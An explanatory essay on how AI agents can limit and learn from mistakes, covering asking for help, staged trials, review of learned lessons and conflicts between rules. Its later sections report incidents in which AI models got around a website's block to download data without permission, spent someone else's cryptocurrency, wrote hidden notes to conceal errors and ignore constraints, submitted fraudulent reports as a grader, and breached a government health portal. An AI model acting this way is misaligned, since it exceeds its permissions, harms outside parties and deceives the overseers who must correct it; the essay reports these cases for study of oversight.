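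Recognising an unfamiliar situation is hard even in a simple game. In CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin always placed at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. Plaut describes an experiment in which the agent could ask an expert to take over. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than having the agent ask at random at the start of each level. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked when it had low confidence in its next action. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at each step, which works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. This second method would work less well if running to the wall did harm.

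*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns to avoid states it can't get out of, and asks for help if it enters one anyway. A person can put back an object that a robot arm has pushed off a table, but help comes too late if an agent has deleted a file that has no copy.

### Undoing, trying a few, or holding back

An agent that can't rely on a mentor has other ways to limit the damage from a mistake, and each has its own price.

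| Approach | What the maintenance agent would do | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversible action** | Move the logs to another disk and keep them for 30 days | Storage and a slower clean-up | Harm that appears after 30 days, or that restoring files can't undo |
| **Staged trial** | Clean ten servers, wait a week, then clean the rest | A week's delay, and any harm to the first ten | Problems that those servers or that week don't reveal |
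| **Safe fallback** | Leave the files alone and alert an engineer | An unfinished task, and perhaps a full disk | What would have happened if it had acted |

Suppose billing reads the old logs on 10 of 200 servers. A trial on 10 servers chosen at random has a 59% chance of including none of those 10, so the agent would probably see no problem and continue to the remaining servers. A trial on 40 servers lowers that chance to 10%, but breaks billing on two servers on average. The company can reduce the harm by keeping copies of the logs during the trial.

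Holding back can make an agent safer with little loss of helpfulness. Plaut reports an experiment that gave 12 language models 144 tool-use tasks each and told them they could quit a task. Another language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Precise instructions on when to quit raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Only mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The experiment did not compare these instructions with a general instruction to be careful, so some of the gain may have come from the reminder about safety and not from the option to quit.

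An agent that always holds back never learns which actions would have been safe. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with no mentor that must either act or fall back on something safe. It acts only in situations fairly close to those it was trained on, and stops acting in any group of situations where the results turn out badly. The average loss per decision from this caution approaches zero as the run gets longer. The proof assumes that results get worse gradually as situations become less familiar, which isn't true of billing, where one missing file is enough to make the job fail.

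Plaut also suggests that agents could learn from close calls, such as a car that misses another by inches. For the maintenance agent, a close call might be a deletion that an engineer reversed five minutes before billing ran. An agent that judges only by results would count this as a success. The mathematics of close calls is unsettled because most theories assume that similar situations are similarly safe, and a near miss is very similar to a disaster.

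### Changing at once or waiting for review

Once the agent has learned a lesson, it can apply the lesson immediately or propose it and wait for a person to approve it. Applying it immediately can prevent the next failure, which may be only hours away, and doesn't depend on an engineer having time to read dozens of small proposals. Review gives someone who knows the billing system a chance to spot a mistake, and leaves a record of who approved the change and why.

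The choice of whether to review lessons before agents use them matters more when many copies of an agent share one memory. Suppose a correct lesson prevents 20 failures a day across a company's servers, and a wrong one causes 20 a day until someone notices. A review that takes two days and catches every wrong lesson allows 40 avoidable failures for each correct lesson it delays. If a wrong lesson would otherwise go unnoticed for ten days, catching it in review prevents 200 failures, so review is worthwhile if more than one in six proposed lessons is wrong. If monitoring would catch a wrong lesson within a day, review is worthwhile only if more than two in three are wrong.

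Acceptance tests also reduce the benefit of waiting for review. If 3.6% of lessons were harmful, the rate FGSE achieved in its tests, review would be worth the delay only if a wrong lesson would otherwise go unnoticed for about 54 days or more.

This calculation simplifies in ways that favor both sides. It counts every failure equally, although one that destroys records should weigh far more than one that delays a bill. It also assumes a perfect reviewer, but a person who approves fifty notes a day may stop reading them closely.

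A company could let a rule that adds a check take effect immediately on the server where the agent learned it, but review the rule before it spreads to other copies of the agent. A rule that removes a check could require review before it takes effect anywhere. Extra checks can also do harm, for example by letting a disk fill up, but that harm is usually easier to see and undo.

If an agent changes its own notes immediately, people can still inspect them later. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote hidden notes during development reminding it to hide errors from users. An unreleased model added instructions to its notes telling it to disregard its constraints, and OpenAI identified 27 affected notes. But inspecting a note later doesn't stop it from influencing the agent in the meantime, which is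 an argument for checking notes before the agent can use them.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a compromise for medical devices that use AI. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. For example, a company that makes software for reading X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners.

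A plan has three parts, which would also suit the maintenance agent:

| Part | What it covers | An invented plan for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Description of modifications** | What may change | The agent may add folders to its list of protected files |
| **Modification protocol** | How to develop, test and release each change | Each addition must pass tests on copied servers, then a week's trial on ten real ones |
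| **Impact assessment** | The benefits and risks, and how the protocol controls the risks | Fewer jobs will break, but disks may fill sooner, so the trial measures free space |

With such a plan, people review a kind of change once, and the agent can then make many changes of that kind quickly. The plan sets the tests, and the point at which the agent must undo a change, before anyone knows which lessons they will apply to. This makes it harder to relax the standard for a lesson that looks promising.

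The weakness of a plan is that it covers only changes someone thought of in advance. Suppose the agent learns that moving logs to the second disk leaves too little room for the monthly backup. It needs to put the logs somewhere else, but a plan about protected folders doesn't allow that. A company should expect the most surprising lessons to fall outside its plan and go to a person for review. Review is slow, but the company also has the least idea what to test for these lessons.

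### Who learned from OpenAI's incidents

It can take a long time for anyone to learn from a real incident. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October 2026. The earliest dates from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

In one June case, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. After the site blocked its first request, the model found a way around the controls. In another case, on 26 June, a model found the details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet online and used the wallet to make a payment it needed for a test. OpenAI did not discover the payment until September.

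Both models foresaw the objection, so a better world model would not have prevented what they did. In its written reasoning, the first repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical. The second questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Such doubts should lead an agent to ask for help, but both models settled them on their own.

Training may even have taught such models the wrong lesson. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks that earlier training runs rewarded cheating that the scoring program missed, and that this may explain why OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the October case, the misbehaving model was itself a grader,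 and it tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation.

OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended monitoring to all training and evaluation. In this case, the developer was the one that learned. Better grading may change how later models behave, but the other measures limit what a model can do, whether or not it has learned anything. Martin reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it weeks later.

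### The Medicare breach

The breach of an Australian government website has the most detailed public timeline because the government tabled emails and text messages about it in parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed the site's files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

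OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

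Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look at why government systems had failed to detect the breach. An outside effect like this is hard for everyone to notice, because the agent has moved on, its developer has billions of other runs to check, and the people affected don't know that anything has happened.

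Services Australia began strengthening the portal's security after seeing the email. In November, the government accepted a review's recommendation that AI companies be required to report such incidents, and Albanese announced a regulator that can impose penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

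By then, OpenAI had published its own voluntary process in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which lets any employee flag an incident. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Cases that need a larger investigation, which may include notifying outsiders, have no fixed timetable, so a breach like this one could still take months. The targets also don't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed, and the time this breach went unnoticed made up more than half of the delay before OpenAI warned Services Australia.

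There is no sign that the agent itself learned anything from the breach. OpenAI, the agency and the government each changed something, and those changes all depended on the records OpenAI had kept of what the agent did.

### When no rule settles what to do

An agent at work can also run into a situation in which every option breaks some rule, and nobody has told it which rule matters more. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, set out what it would need to do:

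1. Recognise that the conflict is new.
2. Work out what kind of conflict it is, such as two duties competing for the same hour.
3. Look for information that might bear on it, and judge how reliable that information is.
4. Propose several courses of action, compare them and choose one.
5. Carry it out and check whether the conflict is over.

In one scenario that illustrates this, an autonomous ship has urgent orders to return to port when a sailor is discovered to have fallen overboard, and it has limited fuel for a search. In 1,000 simulated voyages, a policy that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of returning seemed to work well, but it sometimes turned for home after spotting the sailor. Most people would find that unacceptable, because they regard rescue as a duty once someone is in sight. A policy that gave up the search when fuel ran low, but never left a sailor it had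 spotted, did almost as well at both rescue and return.

Ranking the rules doesn't help when every option fulfills the same duty. In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the autonomous ship can reach only one. Its duty to protect each ship is the same, so the agent can instead compare how much good it would do by going to each. Suppose one ship would bring a ransom of $10 million and the agent has a 20% chance of arriving in time, while another would bring $4 million and the chance is 80%. Going to the first saves $2 million on average and going to the second saves $3.2 million, so the agent should go to the second.

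Then the agent learns from a memo that the second ship has water cannons. If these would drive off the pirates half the time, going there saves only $1.6 million, and the agent should go to the first ship instead. In the simulations, agents that ignored the memo protected ships that could have defended themselves. An agent should also consider the source of its information, and trust a memo from its commanders more than an anonymous post on social media.

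Sometimes a new option removes the conflict. When the ship has to stop a pirate attack and also inspect a drifting object, it can send a drone to mark the object with a beacon, then deal with the pirates and come back later.

Jones and colleagues didn't ask people what they would choose in these scenarios. They also assumed that the agent already had the relevant knowledge, though none of the earlier methods they reviewed provides every kind of knowledge they consider necessary. This is a large assumption for an agent that faces unforeseen consequences. For example, an agent can't weigh a full disk against a failed billing job if it doesn't know that the billing job reads the logs.

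An agent that has learned about billing could still face a conflict. Suppose a disk will be full in ten minutes, which would stop every job on the server. Only the old logs are large enough to free the space needed, but the agent needs approval to delete them and the engineer isn't answering. If the agent ranks one rule above the other, it either breaks billing or lets every job stop. It could instead pause the program that is writing the most data, provided that nothing urgent depends on it, and keep trying to reach the engineer. Afterwards it should record the pause as a single exception.
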